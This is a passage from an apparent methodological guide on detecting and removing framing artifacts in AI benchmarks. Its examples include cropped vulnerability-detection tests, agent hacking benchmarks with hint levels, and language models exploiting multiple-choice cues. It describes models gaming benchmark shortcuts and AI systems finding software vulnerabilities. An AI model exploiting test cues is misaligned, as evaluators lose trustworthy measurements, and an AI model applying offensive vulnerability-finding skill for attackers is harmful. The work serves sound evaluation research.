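| Qwen3-8B | 44.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.1% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 had almost the same F1, but Grok 4.3 got more than twice as many pairs right. GPT-5.2 reached its F1 mostly by flagging nearly everything. Pair-correct rates can also mislead. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed far more pairs, and its net score was lower.

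Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran 61 smaller open models on these pairs. For 37 of all 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have by guessing independently on each, so they were responding mainly to the text that both versions share.

Cropping may cause part of the difficulty, since some pairs can't be decided from the function alone. But the cropped text contains some usable information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. In pairs of nearly equal length, the typical classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time. It responded mostly to code that a repair adds. When a repair removed code instead, its success rate fell to 55%, so it had probably learned to recognize repairs rather than unsafe code.

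Repairs also introduce an artifact in code length. The repaired version was the longer one in 87.5% of pairs, so a model shown both versions side by side could find the vulnerable one that often by picking the shorter. This shortcut doesn't help when the evaluator shows the functions one at a time.

### AISLE's test of a Mythos discovery

Cropping became a subject of public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Anthropic showcased a 17-year-old flaw that the model had found in the operating system FreeBSD. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether much cheaper models could find it too, and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He isolated the vulnerable function, added some explanation of where its input comes from, and asked eight models to assess it.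 All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

This result alone doesn't show whether a model understands the flaw or flags everything, because a model that always reported a vulnerability would also score eight out of eight. The models described the right kind of error and mostly got the arithmetic right, which is better evidence of understanding than a bare "yes". AISLE's original post also included a short, safe exercise that looks like a well-known vulnerability, and many large models wrongly flagged it. But that exercise came from a different program and was written in a different language.

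Two days later, AISLE added the repaired FreeBSD function as a matching safe item, after a reader reported that one of the models still flagged it as vulnerable. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-120B was right every time, while GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time. Several of the false alarms relied on an incorrect claim about how the program stores a number.

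The harm from false alarms depends on how rare real flaws are. If a share π of functions is vulnerable, and a model flags a share s of the vulnerable functions and a share f of the safe ones, then

precision = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

In a codebase of 1,000 functions with one flaw, a model that never misses a flaw but flags two-thirds of safe functions would produce one correct report and 666 false ones, a precision of 0.15%. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take about 111 hours. On a test set that pairs each flawed function with a safe one, the same model would have a precision of 60% and an F1 of 0.75, which looks respectable. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its reports on the codebase to be right.

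The two-thirds figure comes from a single repaired function, which looks more like a vulnerable one than most code does, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary functions is probably lower. But even a rate of 1% would mean about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

The test also covered only part of what Anthropic had claimed. Epoch AI points out that the announcement described a jump in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISLE asked its models to reason about exploitation but did not have them build anything. Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler showcased flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, even though the prompt included hints about what to consider.

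### Semgrep's comparison of files and functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of cropping more directly. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each of the two flaws, then only the vulnerable function, and ran each model eight times in each condition.

On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 runs when given the whole file, and in all 8 when given only the function. By the same standard, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 runs to 8 and Qwen 3.6 Plus from 0 to 6. With the whole file, Opus mentioned the right function in 7 runs, but only after presenting a different finding.

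Part of this improvement is automatic, because a model that receives only one function can hardly name the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the FreeBSD function in all eight cropped runs without explaining the mechanism, and Semgrep's scoring still gave it credit for identifying the correct function. The gains of GPT-5.4 and Opus mean more, because those models also had to explain part of the mechanism. But Semgrep didn't test repaired code, so it is unknown how often they would have explained a nonexistent flaw in as much detail.

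The crop did not help every model. Opus named at least two of the OpenBSD flaw's three components in 0 of 8 runs without the crop and 8 of 8 with it, while Gemini missed the flaw in every run under both conditions. One DeepSeek R1 response mentioned all three components but concluded that the code was safe.

Giving a model a whole file is still a form of cropping, because someone has picked that file out of thousands. Even so, Semgrep's headline conclusion that no model could find the flaws without "extremely revealing hints" is stronger than its results support, because GPT-5.4 partly explained the FreeBSD flaw in two whole-file runs.

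Both companies reached conclusions that suit their products. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, concluded that models do better when conventional analysis first picks out the code for them to examine. This is no reason to dismiss either experiment, especially as both companies published detailed results that weaken their own case.

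### When software does the cropping

AISLE's best argument is that a real attacker doesn't need a person to crop the code. Fort described his first results as an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he added that a *scaffold*, the software that runs a model and controls what it sees, can select the code. Anthropic's own procedure had Mythos rank files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-ranked.

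A scaffold can also skip the ranking and show a model every piece of code in turn. This removes the need for localization, but it takes more computing and creates many more chances for a false alarm. The approach's success then depends largely on how well the system rejects safe code, which a test made only of vulnerable functions can't measure.

AISLE built such a system, which Fort describes in *System Over Model* (2026). For each file, a model first writes a short briefing on what the code does and where untrusted input enters. In a second request, a model uses the briefing to look for vulnerabilities. The system then reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the codebase for evidence against it, and a final request determines whether the finding is kept. The search restores some of the context that a cropped function lacks.

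Three models took part in both of AISLE's experiments on the FreeBSD flaw. When shown only the function, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs but correctly cleared the repaired version in only 5 of 9. Inside the scanner, with the whole file, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and avoided reporting it in the repaired file in 8 of 9. The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms, a trade-off that is usually worthwhile when flaws are rare. However, the 8 of 9 figure seems to count only reports of this particular flaw, so it would exclude false alarms about other code in the file.

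AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core with GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model. Hundreds of reports survived the automatic review. If there were around 500, that is one or two per hundred files, so the full system was far more selective than the models had been on the repaired function. Fort and his colleagues examined the top 30 to 40 reports with coding assistants and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating a memory error that was apparently 26 years old. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

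This is good evidence that cheap models can find real vulnerabilities without a person choosing the function. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because Fort doesn't report how many of the 30 to 40 were wrong, and nobody examined most of the others. He also gives no result for the harder OpenBSD flaw. The prompts narrowed the search in another way, by concentrating on memory errors in C and C++.

An outside attempt suggests that the false alarms can be a serious obstacle. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. It appeared in the results of a second run, but among so many false positives that it was hard to pick out. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic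 in the same release cycle. That is evidence of what AISLE's full system can do, including any expert review it involves, not of what a small model can do alone.

False alarms are also less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender. *CWE-bench* (2026) notes that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender must find and fix all of them. An attacker who can automatically test each report can discard the false ones with little effort, and Semgrep makes a similar point about using working exploits to confirm findings. The base-rate calculation is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a weak model for defense than for considering it harmless. To learn what an attacker could do, an evaluator should test the model with its scaffold on a whole codebase.

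### Scores with and without hints

Tests of AI agents, which can search files and run programs, usually crop the code less tightly. They may still give hints that spare the agent much of the search. A few report results at several levels of help, so readers can see how the hints affect performance.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of real projects and asked for an input that triggers a known flaw. In the standard version, the agent also receives a description that includes the flaw's approximate location, type and cause. In one published example, the description names the vulnerable function. *BountyBench* (2025) reports how one agent performed on 40 real vulnerabilities when given increasing amounts of information. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on web applications and, separately, the spread of an attack through an internal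 network once the agent is inside.

| Test and agent | Information given | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Code only | 3.5% |
| | Code and description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| BountyBench, one agent | No information about the flaw | 5% |
| | General class of weakness | 7.5% |
| | Class and title of the report | 25% |
| | Full report | 57.5% |
| AgentCyberRange, web, GPT-5.5 | Address of the application | 16.1% |
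| | More concrete hints | 33.0% |
| AgentCyberRange, network, GPT-5.5 | Entry point only | 31.7% |
| | More concrete hints | 46.3% |

On BountyBench, the agent solved only one more of the 40 tasks when told the general class of weakness, and another seven when given the title of the report. A title can contain details of the particular flaw, which probably narrows the search much more. Chance also plays some part in these totals, since the agent solved one task with the title but failed it with the full report.

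AgentCyberRange measures how much it helps an agent in web attacks to know where the flaws are. At the middle hint level, the agent is told which addresses within the application are vulnerable, but not what is wrong with them. This raised success rates by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page and 11% of those six steps away. Liu and colleagues name insufficient exploration as the main cause of failure.

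The scores without hints can understate an agent's ability to find vulnerabilities. In CyberGym, an agent that receives only the code gets no credit for triggering a vulnerability other than the one on file, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues confirmed 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities during their experiments. GPT-4.1 is also far behind current models, so its figures show the effect of the description, not what agents can do today.

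A score with hints isn't necessarily inflated, either. Attackers often use published reports of known flaws to target users who haven't installed the fix, and CyberGym's standard version is a reasonable test of that skill. The score becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence that a model can discover unknown flaws.

Priyanshu and colleagues came closer to testing discovery. They gave 27 models a whole codebase and a general description of one class of weakness, and asked which files contained it. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, had an average F1 of 0.229. They then gave each model the repaired codebase, where the right response was to report nothing. GPT-5.5 did so only 28% of the time. Antares-3B, a small model trained specifically to locate weaknesses, scored almost as well on the first part, at 0.223, but reported nothing for only 3.4% of the repaired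 codebases. Granite-4.0-1B reported nothing for all of them, but scored zero on the first part. Both scores are needed because a habit of reporting files would help a model on the first part, and a habit of reporting nothing would help it on the second.

These results probably understate what the models can do. Each model had only 15 commands for searching a codebase. The answer key lists every code file that the repair changed, but a repair often changes code that was never at fault, as Risse and colleagues found for functions. A repaired codebase may also contain other flaws of the same class, so some apparent false alarms could be correct.

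Newer agent tests still differ in how much they tell the model. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) names the type of vulnerability and the source files to review. *CWE-bench* supplies only a *threat model*, a description of what an attacker could try to do. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives models real systems with no planted flaws and doesn't tell them where to look or how to attack.

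## How to detect framing artifacts in a test

An evaluator can check for framing artifacts in order of effort, from methods that need only a spreadsheet to reframing, which requires experts to rewrite items. Only reframing can show whether a particular model exploited the test.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The answer key and simple facts about each item, such as option lengths | A prior-only baseline for each rule | Whether the test is exploitable through a cue that someone thought of |
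| Partial input | Items with an essential part missing | A blind or choices-only score | Whether the test is exploitable by models as they are |
| Trained probe | The same incomplete items, with their answers | A score for the test and one for each item | Whether a model could learn to exploit the test |
| Reframing | Original and altered items, and the model under evaluation | The change in that model's answers | Whether this model exploited the test |

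### Fixed rules and partial inputs

The evaluator first tries fixed rules suited to the test, such as always picking the longest option, pointing to the average position of the targets, or flagging every function as vulnerable. Farrell and colleagues found the length cue in WMDP-Bio with only a simple count.

An evaluator who tries many rules will probably find, by luck, one that seems to work. If 20 useless rules are independent and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than guessing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. To guard against this, the evaluator can search for rules in one half of the test and score them on the other half.

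Partial-input scores depend on the model and the prompt, so the evaluator should try several strong models and treat the highest score as a lower bound on the score achievable from partial input. Balepur and colleagues describe their choices-only scores as a lower bound, even though they told the models to use "any strategy necessary". More reasoning may add little, since GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy rose only slightly when they raised its reasoning effort.

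An options-only test should use the same settings as the official run, because a benchmark can measure skill much better under one setting than under another. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well with the options alone as with the full question when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with the full question than with the options alone.

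### The Test-set Stress-Test

A partial-input run shows what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues developed the *Test-set Stress-Test* (published in November 2025 and since revised) to measure how much a model can learn from such patterns in visual benchmarks.

The evaluator randomly divides the questions into five equal groups, called folds, and trains a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four of them. The training data includes the questions, options and correct answers but no images. The model then answers the questions in the remaining fold. The evaluator repeats this with a fresh copy of the model each time until every fold has been left out of training once, so each question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, this took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

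For a multiple-choice question x, the score s(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, s(x) measures how close the model came. The average of s(x) is the score for the whole benchmark. Brown and colleagues then subtract s₀(x), the same model's score before training:

gain = (1/N) · Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)]

Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer to one question from 0.25 to 0.70. This increase adds 0.45 to the sum, and the model has probably learned something from the other questions that helps with this one. A question that stays at 0.80 adds nothing, because the model could already answer it without the image.

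| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores. The GPT-4o column gives plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions only, so it is not directly comparable with the others.)

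A large gain, as on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, means the questions follow patterns a model can learn. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates. On MMMU, GPT-4o's high blind score, together with the lack of gain from training, suggests knowledge from pretraining, which could include memorised test questions.

The most reassuring pattern is a low score before training and a small gain afterward, as on MMStar. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so an ordinary blind test with this model would have passed both. The training step is worthwhile because it revealed a difference between them, adding 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

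The method's main limit is that the probe trains on correct answers from the test, which a model under evaluation should never see. The 17.9 points therefore do not estimate how much any model's VSI-Bench score is inflated. But a model can learn the same patterns from other questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

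A small gain doesn't show that a benchmark is free of artifacts either. A stronger probe might learn more, and a probe that never receives the images can't detect an artifact inside them, such as center bias. MMMU's gain changes from −0.7 to +5.4 points if one counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, and CV-Bench's varies from about 13 to 18 points between runs, so differences of a few points between benchmarks mean little. Brown and colleagues tested VSI-Bench, CV-Bench, MMMU and VideoMME, and reported "pervasive non-visual biases" in the abstract of their paper's first version. The revised results support such strong wording only for VSI-Bench and CV-Bench.

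Questions about the same room can also end up in different folds, so the probe may learn facts about that room. Keeping each room's questions in the same fold lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

A faster variant replaces the language model with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Like the six-feature classifier for TruthfulQA, it uses hand-chosen features, such as which object the question names and how often each answer is correct in the training folds. It trains in seconds and shows how much each feature contributes to its predictions. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds accounted for 96.8% of the feature importance. The benchmark's dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size with little visual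 information.

The random forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, where always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question scores 34.0%. An evaluator can easily inflate such a probe's score by accident, by including a feature that depends on the answer it has to predict. To check for this, the evaluator can shuffle the answers in the fifth fold and confirm that none of the features for that fold change.

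Scores for single items are less reliable than the score for the whole benchmark. When Brown and colleagues used each probe to select 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal, the two lists shared only about 19. Part of the disagreement may come from the ranking method, since they ranked questions by the gain on each one for the language model and by s(x) for the random forest.

### Reframing tests

An evaluator can reframe a visual or robotic test by moving the object, as LIBERO-PRO did with groceries on a table, or by changing the crop. In a language test, the evaluator can reword the question or the options.

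*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined rewording with re-cropping to test 12 models. The models had to click on a particular button or icon in a screenshot, which the instructions described in about 17 ways, such as by its appearance or by what was next to it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 61.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and OpenAI's Operator scores 36.6%, but UI-TARS missed the target on 20.6% of the reworded instructions and Operator on 13.5%. Paraphrasing alone would not have revealed this difference, because both models missed only about 3% of the time when the changes were purely linguistic.

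When Jandial and colleagues shrank the screenshot into a window on a desktop background, UI-TARS's miss rate rose to 38.9% and Operator's to 33.1%. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the targets also became smaller. Cropping the screenshot around the target raised UI-TARS's miss rate to 33.2% and left Operator's almost unchanged, at 14.0%. An evaluator should therefore include a control that is just as disruptive but leaves the suspected cue in place.

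The answer format can also be changed. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. They measure exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the accuracy with k options and A_FT is the accuracy when the model writes its own answer. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% without options and 62.5% with four, so E = 0.375 − 0.375 = 0. If it instead scores 70% with four options, E is 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points more than knowledge and guessing would explain.

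Large models scored significantly higher on multiple-choice questions than in free text when they could reason after seeing the options. When they had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance. Raman and colleagues attribute the difference to exploitation, but some of it may reflect knowledge. A person who can't recall the name of an enzyme may still recognise it in a list, and E counts that as exploitation too.

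One study replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct", and made it the right answer in one question out of k. This penalises a model that picks the option closest to its own result, and it narrowed the gap between models with and without reasoning.

The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from *matched negatives*, near-copies of an item in which the cue stays the same but the correct answer changes. Examples include the repaired versions of vulnerable functions and the rewritten premises that Srikanth and Rudinger used for language inference. A model that relies on the cue will repeat its old answer. The evaluator should count these repeats separately from other errors, because the new version may be harder.

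### Consistency across variants

Some evaluators reword items without a particular cue in mind, to see how stable a model's answers are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout, and sometimes the correct answer.

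The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For a stricter score, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right in all of 16 runs, four on each question in a family. If c of the six runs on a question were correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

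where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct runs out of six, this is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the values for a family's four questions gives the family's score. On this measure, the average for the five best models was 86%.

Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% follows from the stricter requirement. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions, scattered at random over the families, would get all four questions right in 0.97⁴ = 89% of families. If every run failed independently 3% of the time, only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families would survive all 16 runs. The models' results are close to the 89%, so at this level many of the failures are the same questions failing repeatedly. (Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes failed.)

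The original questions were about as hard as their variants, so the drop does not measure exploitation, and there is no sign that the models depended on the original wording. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had only one, out of four questions. Testing a single version of each question would have missed many of these weaknesses, though finding their causes would still take further tests.

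In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. These errors do look like shortcuts, but visual errors were much more common, at 73%.

Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions and variants because earlier models had failed them, so the scores don't represent performance on everyday requests. People wouldn't necessarily score 100% either. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on the variants, but at the same accuracy, and with independent errors, people would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time.

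### A worked example

A hypothetical test of hazardous biology has 400 independent four-option questions. A model answers 280 of them (70%) correctly, and an evaluator wants to know how much of this score comes from artifacts.

Each result needs a confidence interval. The usual formula assumes that a score's random error follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which for a proportion p from n items is

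[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The reframing and probe results below are differences between two scores on the same items. If b items are right only in one condition and c only in the other, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives an approximate margin of error.

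| Check | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 280 of 400 (70%) | 65% to 74% |
| Always pick the most common letter | 108 of 400 (27%) | 23% to 32% |
| Always pick the longest option | 152 of 400 (38%) | 33% to 43% |
| Choices-only score of the same model | 196 of 400 (49%) | 44% to 54% |
| Gain of a probe trained on the options | 9 points | 4 to 14 points |
| Effect of which option is longest | 10 points | 2 to 18 points |
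| Old answer repeated after the question changed | 12 of 80 (15%) | 9% to 24% |

The evaluator first tests fixed rules, such as always choosing the most common letter or the longest option. The result for the most common letter is no cause for concern. That letter would be right about 110 times even if the writers had assigned the letters at random, because the evaluator picks it after counting the answers. The longest option is right 38% of the time, and the confidence interval excludes the 25% expected by chance, so a model can raise its score by favoring longer options.

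The choices-only score of 49% shows that the model can get many answers without the question, but not how it gets them.

For the next check, the evaluator adapts the Test-set Stress-Test by giving a smaller model only the answer options. The model gets 148 questions right before training and 184 after, with 76 right only after training and 40 only before. The 9-point gain means the right options share features that a model can learn. The model may have missed other shared features because it had only 320 questions to train on at a time. The interval around the gain is also slightly too narrow, because the five training runs share most of their data.

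The evaluator then tests whether the model relies on option length. Experts pick 120 questions at random and write two versions of each, one with the right option longest and one with a wrong option longest. The model gets 90 right in the first version and 78 in the second. It gets 18 questions right only when the right option is longest, and 6 only when a wrong option is. It therefore seems to follow length on about 10% of questions.

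The length cue adds very little to the score. On the 10% of questions where the model follows length, it is right 38% of the time, compared with 25% if it guessed. The cue therefore contributes about 0.10 × (38 − 25) = 1.3 points to the model's 70% score. If the share of questions where the model follows length is anywhere from 2% to 18%, the contribution is between 0.3 and 2.3 points. It is smaller if the model would otherwise have answered some of these questions by skill.

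The last check covers every cue in the options at once, including those nobody has identified. The model answered 196 items correctly when it saw only the options. The experts choose 80 of these at random and rewrite each question so that another of the four options becomes correct. The model repeats its old answer on 12 of the 80. If it ignored the question each time, about 15% of the 196 answers would be undeserved, which is 29 items, or 7 points of the full score, with an interval of 4 to 12 points. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the repeats will be ordinary mistakes.

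The choices-only score was 24 points above chance, but the rewritten questions suggest that answering from the options alone contributed at most about 7 points. An evaluator who stopped after the quick checks would have known that the test was exploitable but could have greatly overestimated how much this model exploited it.

### Small tests

Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer than 400 items. The table gives the approximate number of independent four-option questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shortcut, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

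| True accuracy of the shortcut | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 610 |
| 35% | 160 |
| 40% | 70 |
| 50% | 26 |

With 40 questions, the longest option must be right at least 16 times before the Wilson interval excludes 25%. If the rule's true accuracy is 38%, as in the worked example, this happens a little less than half the time. Failing to find a significant shortcut in a test of this size is therefore very little evidence that the test has none.

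Reframing tests need even more items to detect a modest effect. If the model's correctness changes in 20% of the pairs, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 155 pairs. If it changes in 15% of them, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 470.

The usual formula is especially misleading for a perfect score. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

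Questions that share a source provide less information than the same number of questions from different sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set used ten templates with ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template sets contained the true score about half the time.

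A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. If the 400 questions in the worked example came from 40 research papers, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The test would be as informative as 143 independent questions, and the margin of error on the 70% would grow from about 4.5 to 7.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few sources, even the usual correction for clustering gives intervals that are too narrow. An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier results on a similar test. Qiu found that this worked well for predicting how much single-try scores would vary.

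*CleanScore* (2026), an audit of memorisation, fixed its procedure in advance, drew 200 questions from each of two public benchmarks, and compared five models' scores on the public questions and freshly written versions of them. No combination of model and benchmark met its standard for claiming a difference. There may have been little memorisation, or 200 questions per benchmark may have been too few to detect it.

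### Secret tests

Makers of dangerous-capability tests often keep the items secret, because publishing them could spread hazardous knowledge and let developers train on them. Secrecy also limits who can check the tests for artifacts. Fixed rules and trained probes require the items and the answer key, and reframing tests also require access to the model. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which closed benchmarks delay overfitting but the research community can no longer audit them.

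An independent institute that owns a secret test can run every check except reframing on its own computers, using models with public weights. To run a reframing test on a company's private model, it normally has to send the items to the company's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that this exposes the items in plain text, so the institute has to trust the company not to keep them or train on them. The paper proposes encrypting both the test and the model weights and sending them to a protected area of a processor, where neither side can read the other's data.

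A company that writes a secret test for its own model can run every check, but outsiders can't confirm the results. They also can't find artifacts from the few examples that a report is likely to contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires at least one sample item. One item can show what a test is about, but readers would need many items to see that the longest option is usually right.

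Publishing part of the test helps somewhat. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions, chosen to produce model rankings similar to the full set's, and kept the rest private. But the released questions come from only 28 families, so an outside auditor has few independent examples.

If a test is small and secret, its owner could ask its writers to produce a few hundred extra items under the same instructions, only for the audit. Artifacts that come from the writers' habits should appear in these items too, so outside auditors could look for them there without seeing the real test. If the extra items would be too hazardous to share, the writers could cover a harmless topic instead, although their habits might then be different.

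## How to remove artifacts and report what remains

An evaluator who finds an artifact can build new items without it, remove the items it affects, change the answer format, or keep every item and subtract the artifact's contribution from the score.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Build items differently | Known cues, for current and future models | Expert time, a new check of the answer key, and comparability with old scores |
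| Prune items | Cues in a test that already exists | Coverage, the original mix of questions, and fairness to models that resemble the filter |
| Change the answer format | Cues in the answer options, including unknown ones | Harder marking and a somewhat different skill |
| Subtract a prior | The reported score, with every item kept | Accuracy, if the model didn't use the cue as assumed |

Varying the framing helps only if the variation is unrelated to the answer. If the cat pictures in a collection came from ten cameras and the dog pictures from ten others, the collection would be varied but the artifact would remain. Benchmark makers can instead draw every class from the same mix of cameras. For a location test, they can shift each crop at random so that targets land all over the frame, and for a robot test, they can move the objects and the camera between runs. For multiple-choice items,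 they can choose at random which option will be longest and have the writers match hedges and negations across the options.

Rewriting the wrong options can also push a choices-only score below chance. Ovcharov took questions from the Ukrainian judges' exam and replaced their wrong options with correct answers to other questions, matched for type and length. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, where chance is 25%, while its score with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. A test-taker could reverse the cue by avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options, but would score only (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7%. Ovcharov's view that the new set is just as exploitable therefore seems too strong. More seriously, a model that falls back on preferences like Sonnet's when unsure would lose points, so its score would understate its knowledge.

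Changing the format can remove all cues from the options. In LEXam, the legal test whose options only refer to statements in the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% in a choices-only run. But the statements may still contain cues. If the true ones tend to be longer, a model that sees the question can use this, and a choices-only run would not detect it. Written answers avoid the problem, but they are harder to mark and bring refusals back into the score.

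Subtracting a prior keeps every item. Information gain does this for gaze prediction by giving credit only for what a model adds to the center map. For a multiple-choice test, an evaluator could replace chance in the usual correction with a prior-only baseline b:

inferred skill = (S − b)/(1 − b)

In the 400-question example from the previous section, the model scored 70% and the longest option was right 38% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a skill of 60%, and correcting for the length rule gives 52%. The lower figure assumes that the model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer. But length appeared to add only about 1.3 points to the score in the reframing test, so the true correction is much smaller. Reporting a prior-only baseline beside the score is therefore safer than subtracting it. Ovcharov's correction for letter preferences avoids this problem because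 it subtracts the score that the model's actual choices of position would produce alone.

### Pruning in batches

Brown and colleagues call their version of pruning *Iterative Bias Pruning*. It has four steps:

1. Give each question a score for how well a probe answers it without the image, using a probe that did not train on that question.
2. Remove a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
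3. Train the probe again on the remaining questions and rescore them.
4. Repeat until the planned number of questions is gone or no remaining score exceeds a set threshold.

Rescoring matters because each removal changes what a model can predict from the remaining questions. Among CV-Bench's 64 depth questions about books, for example, a probe would give a high score to the 60 in which the books are closer. Removing all 60 at once would leave four questions in which the books are never closer, so the cue would remain but point to the opposite answer. If the evaluator instead removes small batches and rescores after each one, the scores fall as the two answers become balanced, and the removals stop before the answers are balanced or soon after.

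The loop comes from AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of commonsense reasoning. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) later studied it in detail. AFLite turns every item into a list of numbers, using a network trained on a separate sample. It then splits the items at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An item's predictability is the share of its appearances in the tested part in which the classifier gets it right. AFLite removes the most predictable items and repeats the splits on those that remain.

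AFLite's classifiers usually receive information from the whole item, whereas Brown and colleagues' probe never receives the image. AFLite can therefore detect cues that involve any part of an item, but it cannot distinguish items that are easy because of a cue from items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

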